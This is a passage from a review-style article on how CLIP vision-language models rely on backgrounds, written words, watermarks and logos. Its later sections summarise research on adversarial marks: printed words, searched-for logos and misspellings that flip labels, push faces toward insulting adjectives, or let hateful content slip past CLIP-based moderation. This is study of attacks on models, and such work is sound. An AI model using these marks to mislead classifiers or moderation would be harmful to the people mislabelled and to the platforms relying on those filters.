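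They also tested whether CLIP links animals to scenery when the animal isn't in the picture. For each of eight subjects, including camels, cows, deserts and pastures, they collected 800 to 1,000 pictures and compared them with short texts. The text "a photo of a camel" was closer to pictures of deserts without camels than to pictures of pastures, and "a photo of a cow" was closer to pictures of pastures without cows. Likewise, "a photo of pasture" was closer to pictures of cows than to pictures of camels. For "a photo of a dog", they found no comparable difference between forests and deserts.

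The scenery may have so much influence partly because CLIP keeps little information about where things are in a picture. When Ranasinghe and colleagues had CLIP label each region of a photograph of a bird, it labelled every region "bird", including those that contained only scenery.

The pictures in Waterbirds are collages, a weakness that erasing the scenery can't fix. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP was more accurate on the Waterbirds pictures that most resembled an image in LAION-400M. A gull pasted into a bamboo forest may be hard to classify partly because the whole picture is strange, and results on Waterbirds may not carry over to real photographs of gulls on land.

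### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from real photographs, including some of polar bears on snow and on grass. They wanted to find correlations that CLIP had learned from the web, because most existing robustness tests targeted the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet.

The team searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed mislabelled and damaged photographs, those with several kinds of animal, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half of the picture. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and road, and left out photographs whose backgrounds were hard to classify.

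Next, they had one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, classify the photographs, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy changed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model did best became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

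The main measure is the average drop in accuracy, in which every animal counts equally:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{c=1}^{45}\left(\text{acc}_c^{\,\text{easy}}-\text{acc}_c^{\,\text{hard}}\right)$$

For the model that chose the groups, average accuracy fell from 67.13% to 36.95%, a drop of 30.18 percentage points. These are some of its results for individual animals:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
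|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.62 | grass | 70.91 |
| Black swan | water | 93.63 | earth | 68.87 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.76 | tree | 41.84 |
| Arctic fox | snow | 67.48 | grass | 26.05 |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.92 | hand | 17.02 |

To check whether the easy backgrounds are also the common ones on the web, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. They counted the backgrounds in the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name. Among the polar bear pictures whose backgrounds they could classify, 17 showed snow and one showed grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, which supports the idea that CLIP learned these links from its training data.

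The arctic fox was one of the exceptions, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass, yet CLIP recognised it far better on snow. This is probably because arctic foxes are usually white in winter and brown in summer. The foxes on grass therefore differ from those on snow in coat as well as background, and a brown coat makes them easier to confuse with other foxes. The same problem could affect other animals, because they were photographed against their backgrounds rather than pasted onto them. For example, a vulture has its wings spread in the sky but usually folds them in a tree.

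### The comparison with ImageNet-trained models

Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in models trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision. With the same ViT-B/32 architecture, an ImageNet model lost 15.5 points and OpenAI's CLIP lost 23.5. They concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal, whereas earlier tests had suggested that CLIP was more robust.

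However, a CLIP model chose the easy and hard photographs, which favours finding a drop in CLIP models. Some of the differences between backgrounds could also be chance. Suppose that a model recognises 60% of an animal's photographs on both of two backgrounds, and that there are 130 photographs of each, roughly the average size of a hard group. The difference between the two measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of

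$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{130}}\approx 0.061$$

or about 6 percentage points, so it would exceed 5 points about 41% of the time even though the background had no effect. Chance can't explain an average drop of 30 points, but it can add to the drop, because the team measured the model on the same photographs that they had used to choose the groups.

Results for individual animals also suggest that the groups partly reflect the peculiarities of one model. For vultures, the drop was 45.9 points in the model used to choose the groups, but 8.8 and 15.3 points in two other CLIP models trained on the same data. Some models recognised hyenas or beavers better on the hard background. The drop also depended on the wording of the labels. When the researchers averaged the text vectors from OpenAI's 80 templates, instead of using only the template from the selection step, the first model's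 drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

Wang and colleagues reply that the drop also occurs in models that weren't used to choose the groups. It remained above 17 points in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with other image encoders, and it also appeared in models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) cites CounterAnimal as evidence that examples hard for one family of these models are also hard for others.

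This shows that the drop isn't limited to one model, but it doesn't show that the background causes it. If the hard photographs contain more animals in odd poses, for example, other models will also do worse on them. Such a difference could also explain the drops of about 8 to 20 points in ImageNet models.

The team also repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 choosing the groups. This table compares the drops, in percentage points:

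| Model | Groups chosen by CLIP | Groups chosen by the ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

When Wang and colleagues used the ImageNet model to choose the backgrounds, the ImageNet models in the table lost more accuracy than the CLIP models with the same architecture. They attribute this to the different correlations in the two kinds of training data, and see it as evidence that their method works for either kind of model. The result also means that CounterAnimal can't show which kind relies more on backgrounds in general.

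Even on the original groups, much of the difference disappears when the models compared have similar accuracy on the easy photographs. VGG-11, an older ImageNet model, recognised 73.4% of the easy photographs and 56.1% of the hard ones, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16 recognised 73.1% and 56.6%. Among more accurate models, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 recognised 85.0% and 75.0%, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 recognised 85.4% and 70.3%. ImageNet training therefore gave an advantage of between zero and five points in these two comparisons, on photographs selected using a CLIP model.

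### What remains without the background

If backgrounds cause the drop in CounterAnimal, removing them should eliminate it. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects. For each object, they covered the rest of the picture with grey, cropped around the object and gave the result to CLIP. Each picture yields several cut-outs, so they used the one for which CLIP's probability of the correct label was highest.

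For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points when Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose the cut-out. That isn't possible in practice and could inflate the results. But the gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when they instead chose the cut-out on which five CLIP models were most certain. They conclude that backgrounds are a factor but might not be the main reason the hard photographs are harder.

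On Waterbirds, where the background is the problem, the method raised the same model's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%. So the remaining gap in CounterAnimal is unlikely to come mainly from a failure to remove the backgrounds.

The 8.5-point gap may not exactly measure the effect of causes other than the background. The cut-outs can include slivers of background, so better outlines might reduce the gap below 8.5 points. With a second segmentation method, whose outlines fit objects less closely, the gap was 12.7 points. On the other hand, cropping also makes the animal larger, which could help with hard photographs for reasons unrelated to the background.

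The researchers also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline in addition to the whole picture. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. They count this as further evidence that the hard photographs are inherently harder, but it is weaker evidence because the background remained visible. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP's worst-group accuracy with outlines was 89.1%, and Rubinstein and colleagues attribute its lower score to the background.

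These results matter for later work that uses CounterAnimal to measure reliance on backgrounds. For example, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses it, among other datasets, to test ways of removing an unwanted concept from a model's image vectors. Even a method that removed the background perfectly might leave more than half of the gap.

### Tracing errors to regions of the picture

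In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal and colleagues left the photographs unchanged and examined which regions led CLIP to its wrong answers. Their method is called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder divides a picture into 14 × 14 patches and computes a vector for each. CCI sorts the patches into a small number of clusters with similar vectors, such as the animal's body, the sky and the grass. It then blocks one cluster at a time, so that the encoder can't use information from those patches, and measures how much the similarity to the label falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the importance of that cluster is

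$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

To check these values, the researchers replaced the pixels that CCI ranked as most important in ImageNet pictures with noise, a few at a time. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than it did with other methods' rankings, which suggests that CCI finds regions that CLIP depends on.

For each wrong answer on CounterAnimal, the researchers used a second program to outline the animal and compared the outline with the important regions. If those regions lay mainly outside the animal, the researchers counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they had the language model GPT-4o judge whether the right and wrong labels named things that look alike, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

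CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones were background-driven, while confusions between similar animals made up 60.4% of all errors in CounterAnimal. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of easy photographs ($0.321\times 6.23\%$) and 3.4% of hard ones ($0.466\times 7.26\%$). This difference of 1.4 points accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point increase in the error rate.

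This is much less than the share that disappeared in the experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues, and it is probably too low. CCI measures which regions support the label CLIP chose, not which regions tipped the choice away from the right label. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 0.15 to the picture's similarity with both "jaguar" and "leopard", and the leaves around it add 0.01 to "leopard" only. CLIP then labels the picture "leopard" because of the leaves, but CCI would rate the body as the most important region and count the error as a confusion between similar animals.

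Agarwal and colleagues point out other differences between the photographs. For instance, the flamingos in the easy and hard groups have different poses, so CLIP may fail on a flamingo in the sky because of its shape in flight.

### Controlled backgrounds in COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a dataset that varies the background, size and viewpoint of objects, to separate these influences. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, which include birds and reptiles but also airships and locomotives. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track, producing 33,000 pictures. The team then made 11 further versions of each picture, for example with the object smaller, upside down or seen from another side, bringing the total to 396,000.

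Changing only the background of ImageNet pictures lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 model by an average of 23.8 points. The loss ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of it may come from the editing, because the editing model can distort the object or produce an unnatural picture. Placing each object in a newly generated version of its usual setting would help to separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the changed background.

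The researchers tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models on COVAR. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, with the two kinds of error as percentages of all its errors:

| Change to the picture | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven errors (%) | Confusions between similar classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 15.6 | 43.7 |
| New background, mirrored | 52.3 | 13.8 | 48.2 |
| New background, upside down | 35.2 | 14.2 | 37.9 |
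| New background, other viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| New background, changed size | 25.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |

A new viewpoint and a change of size lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but only the change of size made background-driven errors much more common. They rose from about 7% of all pictures with a new background to 25% when the size changed as well, and their share increased in all 18 models. This fits the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem that the background must give a stronger signal than the animal, since the background fills more of the picture when the animal is small.

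### How much of the drop comes from the background

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, removing the background narrows the 15-point gap between easy and hard photographs by 6.5 points, or about 43%. In the CCI analysis of a ViT-B/16 model, the background's share is only about a tenth. The first figure deserves more weight because it comes from changing the pictures and observing how the answers change. CCI can also miss cases in which the background decides between two similar animals. The best current estimate is therefore that backgrounds account for somewhat under half of CounterAnimal's average drop. The rest probably comes from differences in pose, visibility and coat, and from animals that are easily confused with others.

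The background may explain an even smaller share of the drop for the model used to choose the groups, because that model's 30-point drop also includes chance differences and quirks specific to the model. The estimate is an average over 45 animals, so the grass could explain more or less than half of the 27-point drop for polar bears.

CounterAnimal leaves out photographs in which the animal fills less than half of the picture, and COVAR suggests that CLIP relies on the background most when the object is small. The background could therefore cause more errors than CounterAnimal suggests in pictures taken by drones or distant wildlife cameras.

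## Logos, watermarks and written words compared with the other cues

A written word, a watermark or a logo usually covers a much smaller part of a photograph than the background does. OpenAI's researchers reported two months after the company announced CLIP that such marks can still change the model's answer.

### Written words that override the object

Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder, which are units that each output a single number, by looking for the pictures that made this number high. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they found that some neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One neuron, described in OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *multimodal neurons*, responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

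Because the same neurons respond to things and to their names, CLIP can mistake a word for the thing it names. Goh and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on common household items, and this often changed the model's answer. For a larger test, they printed a word eight times across photographs from ImageNet. In one photograph of a Chihuahua, adding "pizza" lowered the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%, and "pizza" got 83.7%. The table shows how often four other texts produced the wrong label in 1,000 photographs:

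| Printed text | Wrong label | Pixels changed (%) | Photographs that got the wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

These figures come from a simple classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, not from zero-shot classification. The most effective text succeeded in 97% of cases. But Goh and colleagues chose texts they expected or had found to work well, so the rates aren't representative of typical words.

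*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% on SCAM, a large collection of photographs of real objects with misleading writing. According to research the paper cites, writing can have a large influence even when it covers little of the picture, because certain attention heads pass its content to the vector that summarises the whole picture. Attention heads are parts of the encoder that move information between regions of a picture.

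The neurons also show some of the associations that other researchers found in CLIP's labels for people. One responds to the written words "terrorism", "attack", "Islam" and "Muslim". Goh and colleagues made pictures of single printed words and compared their vectors after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to "Muslims", higher than to any other word that doesn't contain "terror". OpenAI also reported a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A neuron's response doesn't show how often CLIP gives a wrong label, but both findings agree with the crime and animal labels in tests on portraits.

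CLIP recognises scripts such as Chinese and Arabic, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script. Chinese characters could still affect its predictions if it had learned to link the script itself with a label.

### A Chinese watermark and the label "carton"

Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 48% of the cartons in the validation set, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

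To test for the shortcut, the researchers laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every picture in the validation set and called the result ImageNet-W. Their characters mean "shortcut" and have nothing to do with cartons, so a model that responds to them is using the presence of the writing and not its content. On average, the watermark lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by 10.7 percentage points. CLIP lost much less:

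| Model | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Drop with watermark (points) | Rise in accuracy on cartons (points) | Rise in average probability of "carton" over all pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 79.6 | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 76.5 | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7 | 4.9 | 12 | 0.03 |
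| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9 | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |

Very little of CLIP's drop can come from wrong "carton" labels. If CLIP had mislabelled even 1% of the pictures as cartons, with a probability of 30% each, the average probability of "carton" would have risen by 0.3 points, ten times the largest rise in the table for CLIP. Part of the actual rise also comes from pictures of real cartons. In the LAION-400M model, the probability of "carton" rose by 13.76 points on these pictures, which make up one in 1,000, so they contributed about 0.014 of the 0.03 points.

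Most of CLIP's lost accuracy must therefore have another cause. The characters may hide part of the object or suggest other labels. Testing with a meaningless pattern of the same size would help to distinguish between these explanations.

All three CLIP models recognised more real cartons with the watermark than without it, which is the better evidence for a link. The validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so rises of 12 and 16 points mean six and eight more correct answers. Li and colleagues also found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION's data, so the open models could have learned the link there. In CLIP, the watermark seems to lead to the answer "carton" mainly when the picture already resembles one, whereas ResNet-50 also gave the label to many unrelated pictures.

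Cartons are probably just the best-known class affected by Chinese watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that these watermarks affect many other classes in popular networks trained on ImageNet.

### Adding logos to objects and faces

Researchers had found the carton watermark by hand. For *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues searched for such marks systematically. They collected about 87,000 logo images from Conceptual 12M, a set of pictures and captions from the web. When they checked a sample of 200, about 2% were not logos. They then gave each logo $a$ a score for a target label $T$:

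$$S_T(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x\oplus a)=T]$$

The score is the share of test pictures that get the target label once the logo is added. Here $D$ is the set of test pictures, $x\oplus a$ is picture $x$ with the logo added, and $f$ gives the model's label. The researchers kept the 50 highest-scoring logos, and one researcher removed any that actually showed the target, such as a logo with a traffic light for the label "traffic light".

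For objects, they chose the ImageNet labels "traffic light", "parachute", "iPod" and "starfish". They tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B with up to four selected logos in each picture. Its overall accuracy fell substantially as the number of logos rose. Precision for the target label fell further and approached zero in some cases.

Precision makes the effect look larger than it is, because each label is right for only one picture in 1,000. Suppose CLIP recognises all 50 iPods in the validation set, and a logo makes it answer "iPod" for 2% of the other 49,950 pictures. Those 999 wrong answers reduce precision to 50/1,049, or about 5%.

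For people, the target labels were negative adjectives. GPT-4 supplied pairs of opposites, such as "innocent" and "criminal", and CLIP had to choose one adjective from each pair. The main text mentions 12 pairs and the appendix 13. The portraits came from the face datasets FairFace and UTKFace. Adding more of the selected logos to a portrait pushed the share of negative answers toward 100% in models trained on LAION's and OpenAI's data. In one set of results, a single logo raised the rate of "greedy" by 40% and that of "cruel" by almost 60%, to nearly 100%. The Adidas logo was among those that made CLIP label people greedy.

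The FairFace pictures are photographs of real people, although *SLANT* describes them as generated by a GAN, a type of neural network. This mistake doesn't change the measured rates.

A rate near 100% also doesn't mean that CLIP strongly associates a logo with the adjective. Suppose that, for every face, the cosine similarity is 0.01 higher for "generous" than for "greedy". A logo that shifts this difference by 0.011 toward "greedy" would change every answer, but a shift of 0.009 would change none. Small shifts can have large effects on the rate when there are only two options and a portrait can't show whether either is true.

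As a control, Qraitem and colleagues added logos drawn at random from the same collection. These changed the results little in any test, so the effects come from particular logos, not from covering part of the picture or simply having a logo in it. Selected logos also made CLIP-based moderation systems miss hateful content.

### Learned link or resemblance

*SLANT* attributes the errors to logos and labels appearing together in the training data. This is plausible for the Apple logo, which the search repeatedly returned for "iPod". But many of the logos returned for "traffic light" contained the colours of a traffic light, and Qraitem and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the error. CLIP could make that mistake even if no training image showed the logo beside a traffic light or had a caption mentioning one.

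For adjectives, the cause is even less clear. The researchers didn't count how often captions of pictures with the Adidas logo contain "greedy" or similar words. Among 87,000 logos, some will raise an image's similarity to almost any word because of their shape or colour. The result gives Adidas reason to worry about how CLIP labels pictures with its logo, but it isn't evidence that people on the web describe the company as greedy.

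Qraitem and colleagues also warn that the associations may not last. A company's reputation and advertising change, so a model trained on newer web data may link the company's logo with different things.

### Misspelled words and wordless symbols

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extended the search to written words and compared three kinds of mark. The first was text that doesn't exactly match the label, such as "senors" for "senior". The second was graphics with text, such as "Japan Cloud" for "Japan". The third was graphics without text, such as red-and-white designs that resemble the Japanese flag, also for "Japan".

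The models had to recognise people's gender and age, whether they were smiling, the type of aircraft or the country in a photograph. To rule out errors caused by hiding something important, the researchers covered the area of each mark with a blank patch and kept only pictures the model still classified correctly. They also measured the final success rates on pictures they had not used in the search. Both steps make the results more reliable than *SLANT*'s.

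The selected marks produced the target label in up to 90% of pictures. Text was the most effective, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Combining text with graphics raised the rate to nearly 100% in some cases. Marks selected with one model also worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%, so their effect wasn't specific to a single model. The rates fell most on SigLIP but remained substantial.

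Success rates were higher for people than for aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that this is because text appears with people especially often on the web. The number of possible labels may also explain the difference. When a model classifies whether someone is smiling, there is only one wrong answer, so a mark that weakens the right answer enough produces the target. When there are many countries to choose from, the mark also has to make the target country score higher than all the others.

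A wordless logo may sometimes have the same effect as a written word. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) reports that multimodal language models, given the golden arches of McDonald's without any letters, described the picture as containing the text "McDonald's". Such errors were most common with circular logos, possibly because many famous brands use them. However, the brand name could come from the language model in these systems, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP's image encoder treats a symbol as text.

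### The four kinds of cue side by side

The table compares the logo studies with the evidence on the other cues. "Demographic cues" means a person's apparent race, gender or age.

| | Logos | Demographic cues | Backgrounds | Accompanying objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | Small, a tenth of the image's size in the 2025 tests | Most of a cropped portrait | Up to half in CounterAnimal, more in many other photographs | Varies, from a ring to a whole person |
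| Source of the cue | Researchers added it | Already there | Already there in CounterAnimal, added in Waterbirds | Already there in ImageNet, added in UrbanCars |
| What the figures describe | The strongest of about 87,000 marks | Mostly average gaps between groups | Best and worst backgrounds in CounterAnimal, fixed backgrounds in Waterbirds | Largest differences in ImageNet, fixed combinations in UrbanCars |
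| Removal from the image | Possible by covering the mark | Impossible without changing how the person looks | Possible with an outline of the animal | Possible if separate, harder if someone holds or wears it |
| Who bears the harm | People who get an insulting label, the brand, users who get wrong answers | Members of the group | Users who need correct labels | Users, and people whose belongings the model recognises less well |
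| Link to training data | No counts for the selected logos | Captions predict CLIP's gender associations | Common web backgrounds match most of the easy ones | Mostly indirect |

Removing a cue doesn't always remove the errors that researchers attribute to it. Rubinstein and colleagues found that isolating the animal narrowed CounterAnimal's gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model, but made almost no difference for two others. The gap stayed at around 10 points in a ViT-L/14 model trained on DataComp and around 6 points in a ViT-H/14 model trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection. For those two models, the hard photographs must be harder mainly for reasons other than their backgrounds. Pasted-in logos avoid this problem because researchers can compare the same picture with and without the logo.

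The evidence about training data is strongest for gender, although even there it is only a correlation. It is weakest in the logo studies, but they provide the most direct evidence that the cue itself changes the model's answer.

### Why the logo figures can't be ranked against group gaps

Logos and written marks have the highest figures in the comparison, with success rates near 100%. OpenAI's FairFace test found a difference of 6.7 percentage points in how often CLIP gave crime labels to men and women. These results don't establish that logos affect CLIP more than gender does, because researchers picked the logos from tens of thousands for their effect on the model and didn't select the men and women that way.

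A hypothetical example shows how much selection matters. Suppose the effects of 87,000 logos on the rate of "greedy" follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The 50 logos with the largest positive effects would still raise the rate by about 35 points on average. Testing the selected logos on new pictures, as Qraitem and colleagues did in 2025, reduces the role of luck in choosing them, but the result is still an estimate for the strongest logos, not for a typical one.

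The same kind of selection would produce extreme figures for people. If Hazirbas and colleagues had reported only the 245 participants whose videos all got harmful labels, the rate would have been 100%.

These studies selected their cues to different degrees. The backgrounds in CounterAnimal were selected, as the logos were. Waterbirds has two fixed backgrounds, so the drops that Ranasinghe and colleagues measured are closer to averages, though they apply only to those scenes. The red circle that Shtedritski and colleagues tested is also closer to an average case than the logos are, because it was one simple mark and was not chosen by searching through thousands of candidates.

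Tests with selected logos are most useful for measuring how badly a logo can mislead the model when someone searches for one, which matters for security. Estimating how often logos cause errors in ordinary pictures requires a sample of logos as they occur in those pictures, including their usual size. *SLANT*'s random logos come closer to this, and they had little effect.

### Comparisons that hold the model and pictures fixed

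To rank cues, researchers would have to measure them in the same model, with similar pictures and labels, and choose each cue by the same rule. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. Sarridis and colleagues tested two models that had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.0% and 83.1%, but whose worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 31.2% and 86.4%.

Li and colleagues come closest to such a comparison for CLIP. They tested the same models with their watermark and with ImageNet-9, which replaces each picture's background with one from a different class. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 4.47 points with the watermark and 3.68 with the new background. The LAION-400M version lost 4.94 and 4.54. The two effects were similar in size, but ImageNet-9 has only nine broad categories, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong than the 1,000 labels in the watermark test.

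*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares a background and a watermark in the same pictures. The researchers pasted birds onto land or water and added a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. By their measure of reliance, the model used the background (4.4) more than the watermark (2.6).

But the background also agreed with the bird more often in the training data, in 95% of the pictures compared with 90% for the watermark. These rates correspond to odds of 19 and 9. On a logarithmic scale, the background was about 1.3 times as strong a clue as the watermark ($\ln 19/\ln 9$), while the model relied on it about 1.7 times as much. The difference in correlation may explain part of the ranking. The experiment also doesn't measure what CLIP learned from the web.

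*From What to How* (2025) compares kinds of failure in CLIP. The researchers looked for parts of the encoder that contributed to a label more than expected and checked by hand what those parts responded to. They found over 220 failures, including ones caused by ambiguous words such as "crane", misleading words in pictures and spurious visual cues. For each label, they measured how reliably CLIP scored true pictures above misleading ones. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but performed significantly worse with ambiguous labels and with text in the picture. These results suggest that written words are a particular weakness of CLIP, but they don't settle how logos compare with race or gender.

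### Whether the theory fits such small marks

The theorem in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* requires a strong spurious cue, which Wang and colleagues interpret as one that fills much of the picture. Logos don't fill much of the picture. The marks in the 2025 study were a tenth of the image's size. If that means a tenth of its width and height, they covered about 1% of the picture, or about two of the 196 patches in CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder.

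However, the formal condition concerns the strength of the cue's signal, not its area, so a small mark can satisfy it if the encoder responds strongly enough. The attention heads that pass written words to the final vector could produce such a response. In the 2025 study, success rates still fell as the marks became smaller, most steeply for wordless graphics and least for text.

A more serious problem for the theory is that each logo is rare. The theorem assumes that the background appears in every picture and almost always agrees with the label. To see what happens with a rare mark, suppose that it appears in a share $f$ of the training pictures, always with the same label, and has strength $\mu$ when present. In the same simplified model, the weight between the mark and the label is about $f\mu$, so the mark changes the similarity by about $f\mu^2$. It outweighs a conflicting animal on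 average only if

$$f\mu^2>1+\sigma_{inv}^2$$

where $\sigma_{inv}^2$ is the variance of the animal's signal. For a background that is always present, $f=1$, and with $\sigma_{inv}=1$ a strength of about 1.4 is enough. Red circles and similar markings appeared in roughly one picture in 100,000 in the data that Shtedritski and colleagues searched. At that frequency, the strength would have to exceed 447, where the animal's own signal has strength 1. The simplified theory therefore gives no reason to expect marks this rare to change many answers, whatever their size.

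Real CLIP training probably favours rare marks more than this model does. An unusual logo may appear in only one picture in a batch, and if that picture's caption contains the brand name, the logo is almost enough to match the two. The theorem's simplified linear loss doesn't capture this advantage.

Written words have another advantage, because CLIP can learn to read from many different words. Web captions often repeat the text visible in a picture, which teaches the model a general link between visible text and captions. "Senors" may be very rare in the training data, but CLIP can still match it to "senior" because the letters are similar. For written words, $f$ should therefore count all pictures whose captions repeat the visible text, not just those with one particular word. The theory fits written words better than wordless logos.

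Researchers could test size and frequency separately by adapting an experiment in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on objects with coloured backgrounds. They could replace the colour with a symbol, then vary its size and the number of training pictures that contain it. If the symbol still overrode the object when it was tiny but common, but not when it was large but rare, frequency would matter more than size.

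## Effects of model size, training data and an added language model

Larger CLIP models usually recognise objects better, but whether they also rely less on misleading cues seems to depend on the test. Sarridis and colleagues found that size made almost no difference in the worst groups of UrbanCars, where both the background and a neighbouring object can conflict with the type of car. Wang and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds.

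### Model size in 194 models

The models that Sarridis and colleagues tested have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Their training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion samples. To see which properties go with high accuracy, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the models once by a property such as size and once by accuracy. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and no models are tied, the correlation among $n$ models is

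$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
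| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.05 between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it depends on the wording of the labels. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 templates instead of one, the correlation rose to 0.19, which is still weak but unlikely to be due to chance with 194 models.

Large models often have newer designs and better data, so the team also looked for models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of models that shared a model family, training data, resolution and patch size, and compared every smaller model with every larger one in its set. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons, by 2.6 percentage points on average. But worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

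The 26 comparisons between model sizes on UrbanCars don't establish Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that making a model larger reduces its worst-group accuracy. Accuracy rose in 12 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one, with changes ranging from −48 to +35 points. The changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so even if all 26 were independent, their average would have a standard error of $24/\sqrt{26}\approx 4.7$ points, which is more than the size of the average change. They aren't independent, because a set of models in four sizes contributes six overlapping comparisons.

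The average fall also comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models. Accuracy on UrbanCars fell by an average of 15 points in their nine comparisons and rose by an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. The large version did worse than the base version in all five SigLIP sets, by between 10 and 48 points. This pattern is too consistent to be chance, but it seems specific to those models rather than a general effect of size.

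### The same models on CounterAnimal

Both studies tested CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-caption pairs. This table shows three of them in order of size:

| Image encoder | CounterAnimal, easy (%) | CounterAnimal, hard (%) | Drop (points) | UrbanCars, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74 | 73.13 | 12.61 | 48.8 |
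| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 78.4 |

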